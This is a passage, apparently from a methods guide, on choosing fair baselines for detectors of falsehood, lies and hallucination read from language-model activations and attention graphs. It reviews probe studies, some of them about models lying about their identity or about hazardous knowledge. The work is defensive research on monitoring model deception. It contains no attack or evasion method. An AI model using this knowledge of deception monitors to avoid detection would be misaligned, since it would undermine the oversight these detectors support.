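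CCS also has weaknesses that can make a new detector look better than it is. Its loss on test data sometimes exceeds 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every input. At the last layer of GPT-J, its accuracy drops when the text ends with a phrase such as "That's right!", while logistic regression on the same activations remains accurate. Using an earlier layer reduces the problem. A study whose prompts happen to end this way could therefore report a large improvement over CCS that would disappear at a different layer. CCS is a fair baseline only for other methods that use no labels.

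### Control tasks and selectivity

A supervised probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, measured this with control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones that follow a fixed rule. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a two-step recipe for parts of speech. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then labels each occurrence of the word with it, so that "walk" might be an adjective throughout. The language model never learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them on test data should have memorised them during its own training. The probe's selectivity is

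$$\text{selectivity} = S(\text{real labels}) - S(\text{control labels})$$

Considering selectivity as well as accuracy can change which probe or layer looks best. On part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but much less selective. Dropout, a common form of regularisation, did not make the neural network probes more selective, although other forms did.

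*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks of this kind may be trivial and unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best solution is a lookup table that ignores context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which directly contradicts other tests in the same study. The paper questions the assumption that control-task accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation, but a rich representation makes words easier to tell apart, which also helps on the control task.

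The hard part of designing a control task for truthfulness is choosing what gets a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task simply as random labels on inputs. If each statement appears once and gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements. Every probe's control score is then about 0.5, so selectivity gives no information beyond the AUROC. A useful control needs units that recur in the training and test data, such as questions with several sampled answers. If a probe can predict a random label attached to each question, it can recognise individual questions and may have relied on this to predict the real labels.

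*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a version that suits truthfulness studies better. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning leads to success when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to test whether the probe can identify positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Against this second control, all 50 probes in the main comparison had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

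A study of answer correctness can shuffle labels within topics in the same way. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 geography questions and 40 of 100 history questions correctly. A detector that recognises only the topic scores the correct answer higher in 4,800 of the 9,600 pairs of correct and wrong answers and ties in another 4,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could also reach about 0.71. If the real probe scores 0.80, its selectivity is about 0.09, compared with 0.30 when the labels are shuffled across the whole dataset.

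The control probes in the chain-of-thought study reuse the penalty strength chosen for the real probe. This keeps the probe setup the same but may slightly favour the real labels, since that penalty may not suit the control probes. Tuning the penalty separately for each would show how much this matters.

High selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes truth, because a probe that detects refusals or plausible wording can have high selectivity too. For truth, the survey therefore overstates what selectivity shows when it treats a high value as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Control tasks can expose memorisation and, if the shuffling respects groups, differences between those groups.

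### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the model's architecture and tokenizer but random weights, so a probe on its activations works like a text classifier with random features. If a probe on the trained model's activations does better, the model has learned something useful for the task, though not necessarily truth. Kunz and Kuhlmann found this baseline, among others, indecisive for grammar. A tuned n-gram classifier usually takes less compute and may score higher than the untrained network's probe.

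An untrained-network control is more informative for methods with several processing steps, which can produce convincing results from noise. Kantamneni and colleagues cite two examples. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks and labels, and found that many aspects of saliency maps (pictures of the input regions that supposedly matter to a network) stayed the same. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised language models and still got interpretable features. Researchers testing a detector with a similar pipeline should run all its steps on an untrained network, and repeat this with several random initialisations, since any single initialisation could be unusually good or bad.

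### Building a strong linear probe

Unlike these controls, a linear probe can be a strong baseline if researchers carefully choose its layer, token position, scaling and regularization penalty.

The layer matters most when training and test data differ. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven types of probe at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUROCs of logistic regression on four kinds of lie. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind, using activations from a follow-up question:

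| Test set | Layer at 20% depth | Layer at 66% depth | Trained on the same kind, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about the model's identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong choices on hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer improves the score on two sets and halves it on another, so copying a layer from an earlier paper is unsafe. Researchers should choose the layer using validation data, though the best of many layers can score well by chance. The last row also shows why the sign rule matters. A supervised probe learns its sign from training data, so 0.14 is a clear failure, but the rule for CCS would turn it into 0.86.

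More complex probes helped little. Averaged over both depths and all four sets, logistic regression scored 0.47, and the best alternative, which first projects activations onto two dimensions, scored 0.48. A probe with quadratic terms scored 0.42. Moustafa and colleagues may have hurt the quadratic probe by training on single tokens but testing on the average activation of the response. Before the sigmoid, a linear probe's score on the average activation equals the mean of its scores on the individual tokens, but this does not hold for a quadratic probe.

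The choice of token can introduce a shortcut. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single autoencoder feature with an AUROC of 0.82 that responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A probe at the last token picks up this difference. A truthfulness study should make all items end with the same token, then compare probes trained on activations at that token, at the last answer token, and averaged over the answer.

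A penalty on large weights discourages a probe from using numbers in the activation that vary little. If one number has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another of 10, the first needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, which makes a squared penalty 10,000 times larger. Subtracting each number's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes this imbalance. The means and standard deviations must come from the training data.

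The penalty itself needs a wide search, especially with fewer items than weights. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten strengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$. Their way of choosing among them depends on the amount of data:

| Labelled training items | How they choose the setting |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Best score on the training items |
| 4 to 12 | Train on all but two items, test on those two, and repeat for all splits |
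| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | Hold out 20% for validation |

With 280 items, the last rule leaves 56 for validation, and an accuracy of 0.80 on that many items has a standard error of 0.05. Cross-validation would be better for a study of that size, since linear probes take seconds to train.

The linear probe should get the same tuning budget as the new method. If the researchers tried 200 versions of their detector, including any they tried informally and discarded, they should also try 200 versions of the probe, for example all combinations of five layers, four ways of reading the tokens and ten penalties. Both methods should also get the same number and kind of labels, because some detectors learn from several graded answers per question while the baseline learns from one.

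### Attention probes against pooled linear probes

How much the pooling of tokens matters is clear from Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*. They predict from the prompt whether a model will answer wrongly. Their linear baseline averages the activations of all prompt tokens at the last layer. Their attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. With a learned vector $q$ and activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it computes

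$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \hat{h} + b)$$

For three tokens with $q \cdot h$ of 0, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If only the third token carries a signal, with strength 3, the attention probe returns 2.36 and a plain average returns 1. Averaging weakens the signal more in a long prompt. Averaging $n$ tokens divides a signal at one of them by $n$ but divides independent noise by only $\sqrt{n}$, so a 100-token average has a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio of the token that carries the signal.

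When $q = 0$, the attention probe weights every token equally and is the same as the mean-pooled linear probe. Both probes use a linear final classifier, so they differ only in how they pool activations across tokens.

The paper claims gaps of up to 23.1 AUROC points (hundredths of AUROC), but its main results do not contain one that large. With the same labels for both probes, the gaps before the model answers are:

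| Dataset | Models | Smallest gap | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | −2.5 | 4.4 | 16.0 |
| BoolQ | 4 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.4 |
| RAGTruth | 3 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 | −13.9 | −4.4 | 5.2 |

In the first three datasets, which form the main comparison, the largest gap rises to 21.5 when the attention probe is trained on "soft" labels, the share of wrong answers among ten samples. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not train the linear probe on these labels, so that gap reflects both better labels and better pooling.

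The attention probe and the linear baseline may also have used different layers. The linear baseline always used the last layer, but the paper does not state which layer the attention probe used in the main results. In the paper's analysis, middle layers were usually among the best. No linear probe used the last token or the best layer, and either change might have narrowed the gap.

BoolQ is the best evidence that pooling is the linear probe's main handicap. Before the answer, the attention probe leads the linear probe by 2.0 to 22.4 points. After the answer, the two differ by less than one point on every model, so the paper's claim that the attention probe's advantage disappears on yes-or-no questions holds only there. On three of the four models, the attention probe scored about the same before and after the answer, so the answer gave it little new information. The linear probe gained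 13 to 22 points on those models, most likely because it no longer had to average over the prompt.

An attention probe can always reproduce the mean-pooled probe on the same layer, so the negative gaps should occur only if training fails or the attention probe overfits. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen2.5-3B, the attention probe scored exactly 50.00 both before and after the answer, which suggests that it gave every item the same score. Researchers who add an attention probe as a baseline should check for such failures and start training from $q = 0$.

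A paper whose only baseline is a mean-pooled linear probe at the last layer shows very little about its own method. In the main comparison, changing the pooling rule, and perhaps using a better layer, gained 8.6 points on average without any new idea about truth. A new method that beats that baseline by ten points, even one that uses graphs, could have improved for the same reason. The minimum baselines are a linear probe at the best token and layer and an attention probe on the same tokens as the new method.

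### How gains shrank in the sparse autoencoder study

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same issue by strengthening the baseline after a new method, the autoencoder probe, had started to look good. Their probes select the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differs most between the two classes and run logistic regression on them. The study covered scarce data (2 to 1,024 training items), unbalanced classes, corrupted labels and changes in the text, all of which might favour a short list of meaningful features. The autoencoder probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions.

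An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. It used one dataset and took each feature's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this pooling too and counted how often the autoencoder probes won:

| Autoencoder probe reads | Baseline reads | Autoencoder probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
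| Last token or maximum, whichever validates better | Last token or attention pooling, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Pooling only the features of the method being tested raised its win rate ninefold, and giving the baseline a suitable form of pooling removed more than half of those wins. The percentages fit counts of 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 datasets, although the text mentions 60, so the changes depend on a handful of datasets. Pooled features may still offer some real advantage, since the win rate with pooling on both sides was 8.7%, compared with 2.2% without pooling.

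Bricken and colleagues had pooled their baseline too, taking the maximum of each number in the activation across tokens. Using the same pooling for features and activations was unfair to the baseline. A feature's maximum shows whether the feature occurred anywhere in the text, but the information in an ordinary activation usually lies in combinations of numbers, which are lost when each maximum is taken separately. For example, suppose two tokens have activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores them 6 and −6, but it gives the pooled activation, (3, 3), a score of 0. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling worked poorly for activations, so they gave the baseline attention pooling instead.

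They acknowledge that a better autoencoder probe might still do better. Gallifant and colleagues reported better performance from a probe that used autoencoder features from many tokens, but they compared it only with single-token baselines. Moustafa and colleagues found that autoencoder features and ordinary activations performed similarly in Gemma-2-27B.

### Reproducing a published score first

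Even a well-chosen baseline is worthless if the code has a bug, and researchers have little incentive to look for bugs that make their own method look better. They can guard against this by reproducing the baseline's published score before applying it to new data. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did so before using probes to detect falsehoods from Chinese models about censored topics. They rebuilt a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for Llama-3.3-70B, with the same layer, penalty and training statements, and got results that matched the published ones. They then trained new versions for two Qwen3 models:

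| Model | Test data | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (reproduction) | Role-playing | 0.963 | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | Role-playing | 0.791 | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 0.606 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Role-playing | 0.817 | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.527 | 13% |

The role-playing reproduction in the first row makes a bug a less likely cause of the 0.527 score than the models, the data or the way the probe reads them. Casademunt and colleagues used every response token in that reproduction but only the last token on TruthfulQA, so token position could account for part of the drop. The reproduction can't detect mistakes specific to the Qwen3 models, such as a wrong prompt format.

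The reproduced probe may be a weak baseline for a new task. It was trained on pairs of identical statements under instructions to be honest or dishonest, not on TruthfulQA. A detector trained on TruthfulQA should easily beat 0.606, and so should an ordinary linear probe trained on the same labels. The reproduced probe's threshold also transferred poorly. Casademunt and colleagues set it to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, but on censored topics the Qwen3-32B probe flagged 43% of truthful responses.

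A group that cannot run a 70-billion-parameter model can reproduce a result from a smaller one, such as the 0.96 that Marks and Tegmark report on negated translations with a 13-billion-parameter model. If a new implementation scores 0.80, likely causes include a layer index that is off by one, activations taken from padding instead of the last token, and reversed labels in one dataset. The group should find the error before comparing the baseline with its own detector, because afterwards it will know which of the two a correction would favour.

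## Baselines for graph-based detectors

A tuned linear probe is also the first baseline for a detector that turns the model's computation into a graph, but beating it does not show that the graph matters. Such a detector reads more layers than the probe, and it may also reduce what it reads to a few dozen summary statistics and classify those with decision trees. Any of these differences could let it beat the probe even if the links in the graph contain no information about truth.

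### Three ways to build a graph

The neuron graphs in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* have one node for each neuron, which here means one of the numbers in an activation. A researcher runs a text through the model, records the value $h_{ti}$ of every neuron $i$ at every token $t$, and links each pair of neurons by their correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (h_{ti} - \bar h_i)(h_{tj} - \bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (h_{ti} - \bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (h_{tj} - \bar h_j)^2}}$$

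Correlation ignores each neuron's mean and scale, so two neurons with the values 1, 2, 4 and 10, 20, 40 at three tokens have a correlation of 1. A linear probe on the averaged activation, by contrast, uses the means. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs, and a short text provides only a few values for estimating each correlation. If two neurons have independent, normally distributed values, their correlation is stronger than ±0.5 about 14% of the time over 10 tokens and 2.5% of the time over 20. A graph that keeps only links above such a threshold therefore tends to have fewer links for longer texts, and a detector could learn to infer text length from the number of links.

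In an attention graph, the nodes are tokens. Each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) gives every token a set of weights on itself and the earlier tokens, which add up to 1. Here is an invented head with two prompt tokens and two response tokens:

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (prompt) | 1.0 | | | |
| Token 2 (prompt) | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
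| Token 3 (response) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Token 4 (response) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) turn each attention weight $w$ into a distance, $1 - w$. They treat the prompt tokens as already joined and find the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. If the response consists of tokens 3 and 4, which connect at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, the head's topological divergence is the total, 0.7, or 0.35 per response token. The divergence is high when the response attends only weakly to earlier tokens, which may mean that the prompt does not support the response.

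A simpler measure is the sink score, the average attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens. Token 1 has a sink score of (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.65, and token 2 has 0.30. The name comes from attention sinks, tokens such as the start-of-text marker that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) introduces SinkProbe, a logistic regression that takes the largest sink scores of every head as input.

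Binkowski and other colleagues had earlier proposed using the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that usually describes how well connected a graph is. But tokens attend only backwards, so this matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Binkowski and colleagues show that each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus its attention to itself, here −0.35 for token 1 and 0.10 for token 2. These eigenvalues are totals over a token's links and don't identify which tokens the links join.

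Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, keep the whole graph. In their detector, CHARM, each link $x_{ij}$ holds the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in all heads and layers, and each node holds the token's attention to itself and, optionally, its activation. A graph neural network then updates each token's vector using the tokens it attends to:

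$$h_i' = \text{up}\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j} \text{msg}(h_i, h_j, x_{ij})\Big)$$

The functions "msg" and "up" are small neural networks trained on the labels. To classify a whole response, CHARM averages the final vectors over the tokens.

An attribution graph links learned features by how much each contributes to later ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) obtains these features from transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates one MLP block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector independently. Each of the paper's transcoders has 131,072 features but activates at most 128 for any token. If a feature has an activation of 2.0 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to a later feature's input, the link between them has a weight of 0.6. To build the graph, an algorithm starts from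 the most likely next tokens and follows the strongest contributions back to the input.

### A ladder of controls

To find out which part of a graph-based detector produces its score, researchers can remove the graph and restore it in steps. The AUROCs in this table are invented:

| Input | What it keeps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Node features without edges | The values at each node | 0.70 |
| Node features and simple totals | Also each node's number of links (its degree) or the attention it receives | 0.75 |
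| Graph with shuffled edges | Node features and the overall set of link weights | 0.71 |
| Graph with rewired edges | Also each node's totals | 0.75 |
| Real graph | Also which nodes are linked | 0.76 |

A detector that uses the real graph scores 0.06 higher than one that uses only the node features. Shuffling the edges assigns the link weights to random pairs of nodes, so the shuffled graph's gain of 0.01 can come only from the larger classifier or from overall properties such as the number of links. Rewiring changes which nodes are linked but keeps each node's link totals, and these totals account for another 0.04. Only the remaining 0.01 depends on which nodes are linked. In this example, a simple classifier on the totals does as well as a graph network on the rewired graph, so a study could report nearly the same score without any graph method.

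To rewire a graph whose links all have the same weight, the researcher repeatedly picks two links, from a to b and from c to d, and replaces them with links from a to d and from c to b. With attention weights, the researcher moves part of the weight instead, and must never let a token attend to a later one. In the example above, the researcher can shift 0.3 of token 3's attention from token 1 to token 2, and 0.3 of token 4's attention from token 2 to token 1. Every token still gives and receives the same total attention, so the sink scores and the Laplacian eigenvalues do not change. The topological divergence rises from 0.35 to 0.60 per response token, which shows that it does depend on the links.

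Researchers have to retrain the detector on the altered graphs. A detector trained on real graphs may fail on shuffled ones just because they are unfamiliar, which would make graph structure seem more important than it is. Researchers should also repeat the random shuffling several times and tune the version without edges as carefully as the full detector.

The last step is an addition test (conditional probing), which measures whether adding the graph to an ordinary probe's input improves on that input alone. A graph can pass all the earlier controls and still fail this test if a linear probe already finds the same information.

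### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues' method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), shows how much of this ladder a careful paper can cover and what it may still leave out. Researchers at Meta released it in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It judges single steps in the written reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. A transcoder replaces the MLP block in every layer.
2. An algorithm builds an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step.
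3. CRV keeps the nodes and links behind about 80% of the influence on the next token and computes summary features from them.
4. Gradient-boosted decision trees learn from these features to predict whether the step is wrong.

The features come in three families. Global features are the number of nodes, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy over next tokens. Node features describe activations, influence on the output, and how the active features are spread over the layers. Topological features include the density of the graph, the most central nodes, and the length of paths from input to output.

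Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared it with ten baselines: five scores from the output, three scores from the path of the activations through the layers, and two trained probes. The last two columns come from the appendix:

| Test set | CRV | Best baseline | Linear probe | Logistic regression on the graph features | CRV, graph from before the step |
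|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.7587 | 0.5881 | 0.5291 | 0.764 | 0.6866 |
| Arithmetic | 0.9247 | 0.7645 | 0.5422 | 0.895 | 0.8595 |
| GSM8K | 0.7017 | 0.6255 | 0.5586 | 0.738 | 0.7032 |

The decision trees account for little of CRV's lead. Logistic regression on the same graph features scores 0.03 lower than the trees on arithmetic but higher on the other two datasets, and it beats the linear probe by 0.18 to 0.35.

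The links also seem to matter less than the nodes. On arithmetic, removing the topological features lowers the AUROC from 0.9247 to 0.9089, a drop of about a tenth of CRV's lead over the best baseline. Removing the node features lowers it to 0.8831. Zhao and colleagues note that the topological features matter least on this task. However, removing them still leaves some information from the edges, because the influence scores and the choice of nodes also come from the graph. The feature families may also overlap, in which case removing one at a time understates what each contributes. A version that uses only the activations of the transcoder features, without tracing attributions, would separate the contribution of the nodes from that of the links.

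Another concern is that CRV trains a classifier on features that include two output scores, the top probability and the entropy, while the output baselines use one score at a time, without training, and read only the last token of the step. The ablation largely resolves this concern for arithmetic, where CRV still reaches 0.8962 without any of the global features. The best arithmetic baseline, the energy score, which measures the overall size of the logits, reaches 0.7645. On GSM8K, CRV leads by only 0.076, and the ablation does not cover that dataset. Training a classifier on several output scores raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.07 on Wang's financial datasets, so a similar classifier might close much of the gap on GSM8K. It should include the lowest token probability in the step, since a wrong number may come before the last token.

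The appendix also shows that Zhao and colleagues put effort into tuning the linear probe, although it remained weak. They tried all 32 layers and tested a probe on the last token, which did slightly worse than averaging over the step. For the neural-network probe, they searched a grid of 1,920 settings. But the best layer for both probes on the Boolean and GSM8K sets was layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings. The average embedding depends on which tokens occur in the step, regardless of their order or context, so these two probes are in effect text-only baselines. The Boolean set has one error in about 500 steps, so even 5,000 validation steps would contain only about ten errors, and the choice of layer could be mostly noise. In Wang's study of financial calculations, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.75 to 0.76. That task is different, but the result is a reason to check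 the probe before concluding that activations contain almost no signal here.

The biggest gap in the comparison concerns the text. CRV reaches 0.8595 on arithmetic when the graph comes from the last token before the step. Zhao and colleagues see a clear advantage for the graph taken after the step, which is true for the two synthetic sets, but on GSM8K the earlier graph does no worse. A graph computed before the model writes the step cannot be a trace of the error being made. It may contain the model's plan or reflect that some steps are harder than others.

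Simple cues could reveal difficulty. Because Zhao and colleagues discard all steps after the first error, a wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution, and it may tend to come late. In GSM8K, the labelling instructions count introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct. The total number of active transcoder features is one of the measures that separate right from wrong steps in GSM8K. Each token can have up to 128 active features per layer, so this total probably grows with the length of the text so far. CRV keeps its lead when the number of operators in the arithmetic problems is fixed, so problem size cannot explain all of that lead. A classifier that uses the step number, the length of the text and the size of the numbers would take minutes to run and would show how much of the lead remains after accounting for these cues.

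The Boolean result is also based on very few errors. Only 0.2% of the 126,624 steps are wrong, which leaves about 50 errors in the test set. To catch 95% of them, CRV also has to flag 79% of the correct steps, which produces about 20,000 false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how rare errors are.

Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and say that it requires too much computation for practical use, so they would not regard all of this as criticism. They trained the transcoders on 32 data-centre graphics cards, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. They aim to explain errors, and their best evidence is a case in which they corrected one. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step and identified a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this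 feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature.

An ordinary probe with an AUROC of 0.92 would not have led to either repair, so a detection baseline cannot refute this part of the work. The claim to insight still needs its own controls, such as switching off other, equally active features and counting how often the answer improves, or looking for the multiplication feature using activations alone. Each repair changed a single feature, and neither shows that the shape of the graph causes errors.

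### Topological divergence and SinkProbe

Detectors based on attention graphs are cheaper than CRV because they need no transcoders. Bazarova and colleagues built TOHA, a detector for answers that should rely on a supplied document. It uses 100 labelled examples to find up to ten heads in which hallucinated answers have a higher topological divergence, and then averages the divergence over those heads. On LLaMA-2-13B, they also compared it with a linear probe trained on exactly 100 examples:

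| Dataset | TOHA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.56 | 0.55 |

This is a fair test for a user with few labels, but it does not isolate the effect of the graph, because TOHA chooses among heads while the probe has to learn thousands of weights. Bazarova and colleagues come closer to isolating it in a second experiment, where they train the same type of classifier on different features of all the attention heads. On Mistral-7B and CoQA, the classifier scores 0.98 with divergence and 0.77 with the best alternative, the entropy of the attention weights. On Llama-2-7B and MS MARCO, divergence leads by only 0.75 to 0.73.

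These comparisons omit a simpler score, which is one minus the average of each response token's strongest attention weight to an earlier token. The divergence per response token can never exceed this score, because linking every response token to the earlier token it attends to most connects them all to the prompt. The two scores are equal in the four-token example, both before and after rewiring, and they are always equal for a single-token answer. Researchers who want to show that the topology matters should compare the divergence with this simpler score, which takes one line of code.

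SinkProbe provides a broader comparison of attention features. Binkowski and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets and gave all the trained methods the same logistic regression and the same five cross-validation folds. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging each method over all 28 gives something close to the lower steps of the ladder:

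| Features of each head | Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix | Attention of tokens to themselves | 0.786 |
| Log-determinant of the attention matrix | Attention of tokens to themselves | 0.794 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | Attention received, minus attention to self | 0.805 |
| Lookback ratio | Attention paid to the response rather than the prompt | 0.812 |
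| Topological divergence | Shortest links from response to prompt | 0.812 |
| Sink scores | Attention received | 0.824 |

The first two rows use no links between tokens, again because the matrix is triangular. Adding links raises the average by only 0.01 to 0.04. Topological divergence, the only one of these features that requires finding a path through the graph, does no better than the lookback ratio and slightly worse than the sink scores. This differs from Bazarova and colleagues' CoQA result, possibly because many of these seven datasets contain questions without a supporting document, and TOHA was designed for tasks that include one.

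SinkProbe's lead is small and partly due to tuning. In 21 of its 23 wins, it beats the next-best method by at most 0.014. Binkowski and colleagues report the best of nine values for $k$, the number of sink scores per head, while the lookback ratio and the divergence have no such setting. At $k = 100$, the classifier for Llama-3.2-3B has 67,200 features, compared with 672 for a method that uses one number per head. The methods therefore used the same classifier with different numbers of features. However, SinkProbe performs well with fewer than ten scores per head, so its results do not depend on very large inputs.

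The sink-based detector is compared only with other methods that use attention, so the comparison does not show whether any of them beats a linear probe on activations or a text classifier. A text classifier is an important baseline here because the top sinks are mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format. Texts with fewer than 100 tokens also have too few tokens to give 100 sink scores, and the value used to fill the gaps could reveal the text's length.

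### CHARM's evidence that structure helps

The strongest case for graph structure comes from CHARM, in which Frasca and colleagues removed the graph and retrained the detector. They used five datasets: two with token-level errors, in document-based answers (NQ) and news summaries (CNN), and three with response-level errors, in film facts, WinoBias (who a pronoun refers to) and mathematics.

| Detector | NQ | CNN | Films | WinoBias | Maths |
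|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.719 | 0.744 | | | |
| Average of neighbours' self-attention | 0.660 | 0.701 | 0.786 | 0.638 | 0.774 |
| CHARM without the graph | | 0.708 | | | 0.806 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM, attention and layer 24 | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

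Restoring the graph raises the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.754 on CNN and, using activations from layer 32, from 0.806 to 0.817 on the mathematics set. Frasca and colleagues conclude that message passing on the graph clearly helps.

The control without a graph uses only the nodes, so it removes all attention between different tokens as well as the graph structure. The gain could therefore come from how each token's attention is split between the prompt and the response. On CNN, logistic regression on the lookback ratios, which measure this split, reaches 0.744, so about 0.036 of the 0.046 gain is available without a graph network. On the mathematics set, the best linear probe scores 0.781, so more than two thirds of CHARM's lead over it comes from replacing the linear probe with a larger network on the nodes.

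In the table, neither version of CHARM beats a linear probe on every dataset. The attention-only version does worse than the probe on WinoBias and mathematics. The version that adds activations does worse on NQ and CNN, presumably because the larger input leads to overfitting. A study that reports the better version for each dataset has to choose between them on validation data.

CHARM's better version beats the strongest simpler method on each of the five datasets by between 0.010 and 0.018. Some lead is expected, because Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can approximate the lookback ratios as closely as desired. A consistent gain on five different tasks is still better evidence that graph structure helps than a large gain on one, although the averages come from only three training runs.

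SinkProbe's results do not contradict a gain of this size. Binkowski and colleagues cite CHARM but do not compare SinkProbe with it, or with HalluZig (2026), which applies another topological method, zigzag persistence. The closest link between the SinkProbe and CHARM studies is the Laplacian eigenvalues, which SinkProbe beats by 0.019 on average. CHARM beats them by 0.074 on film facts using attention alone, but averaging the self-attention of neighbouring tokens already gains 0.057 on film facts. The two studies also use different models and datasets.

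CHARM's efficiency tests also suggest that a few strong links provide most of the useful information. On NQ, keeping only links with a weight above 0.5 removes more than 99% of the possible links but lowers the area under the precision-recall curve only from 0.403 to 0.384. Since a token's weights in one head add up to 1, at most one link per token and head can exceed 0.5. A detector that uses each token's strongest weight might therefore perform almost as well as CHARM.

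None of these four papers shuffles or rewires edges in its main experiments, so it is unclear how much of CHARM's small lead depends on which tokens are linked. A small group could test this on stored attention weights without running the language model again. The group would need to train the same graph network on real and rewired graphs, train a classifier on sink scores and the strongest attention weights, and give all three models the same activations.

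## Splits, transfer tests and error bars on small data

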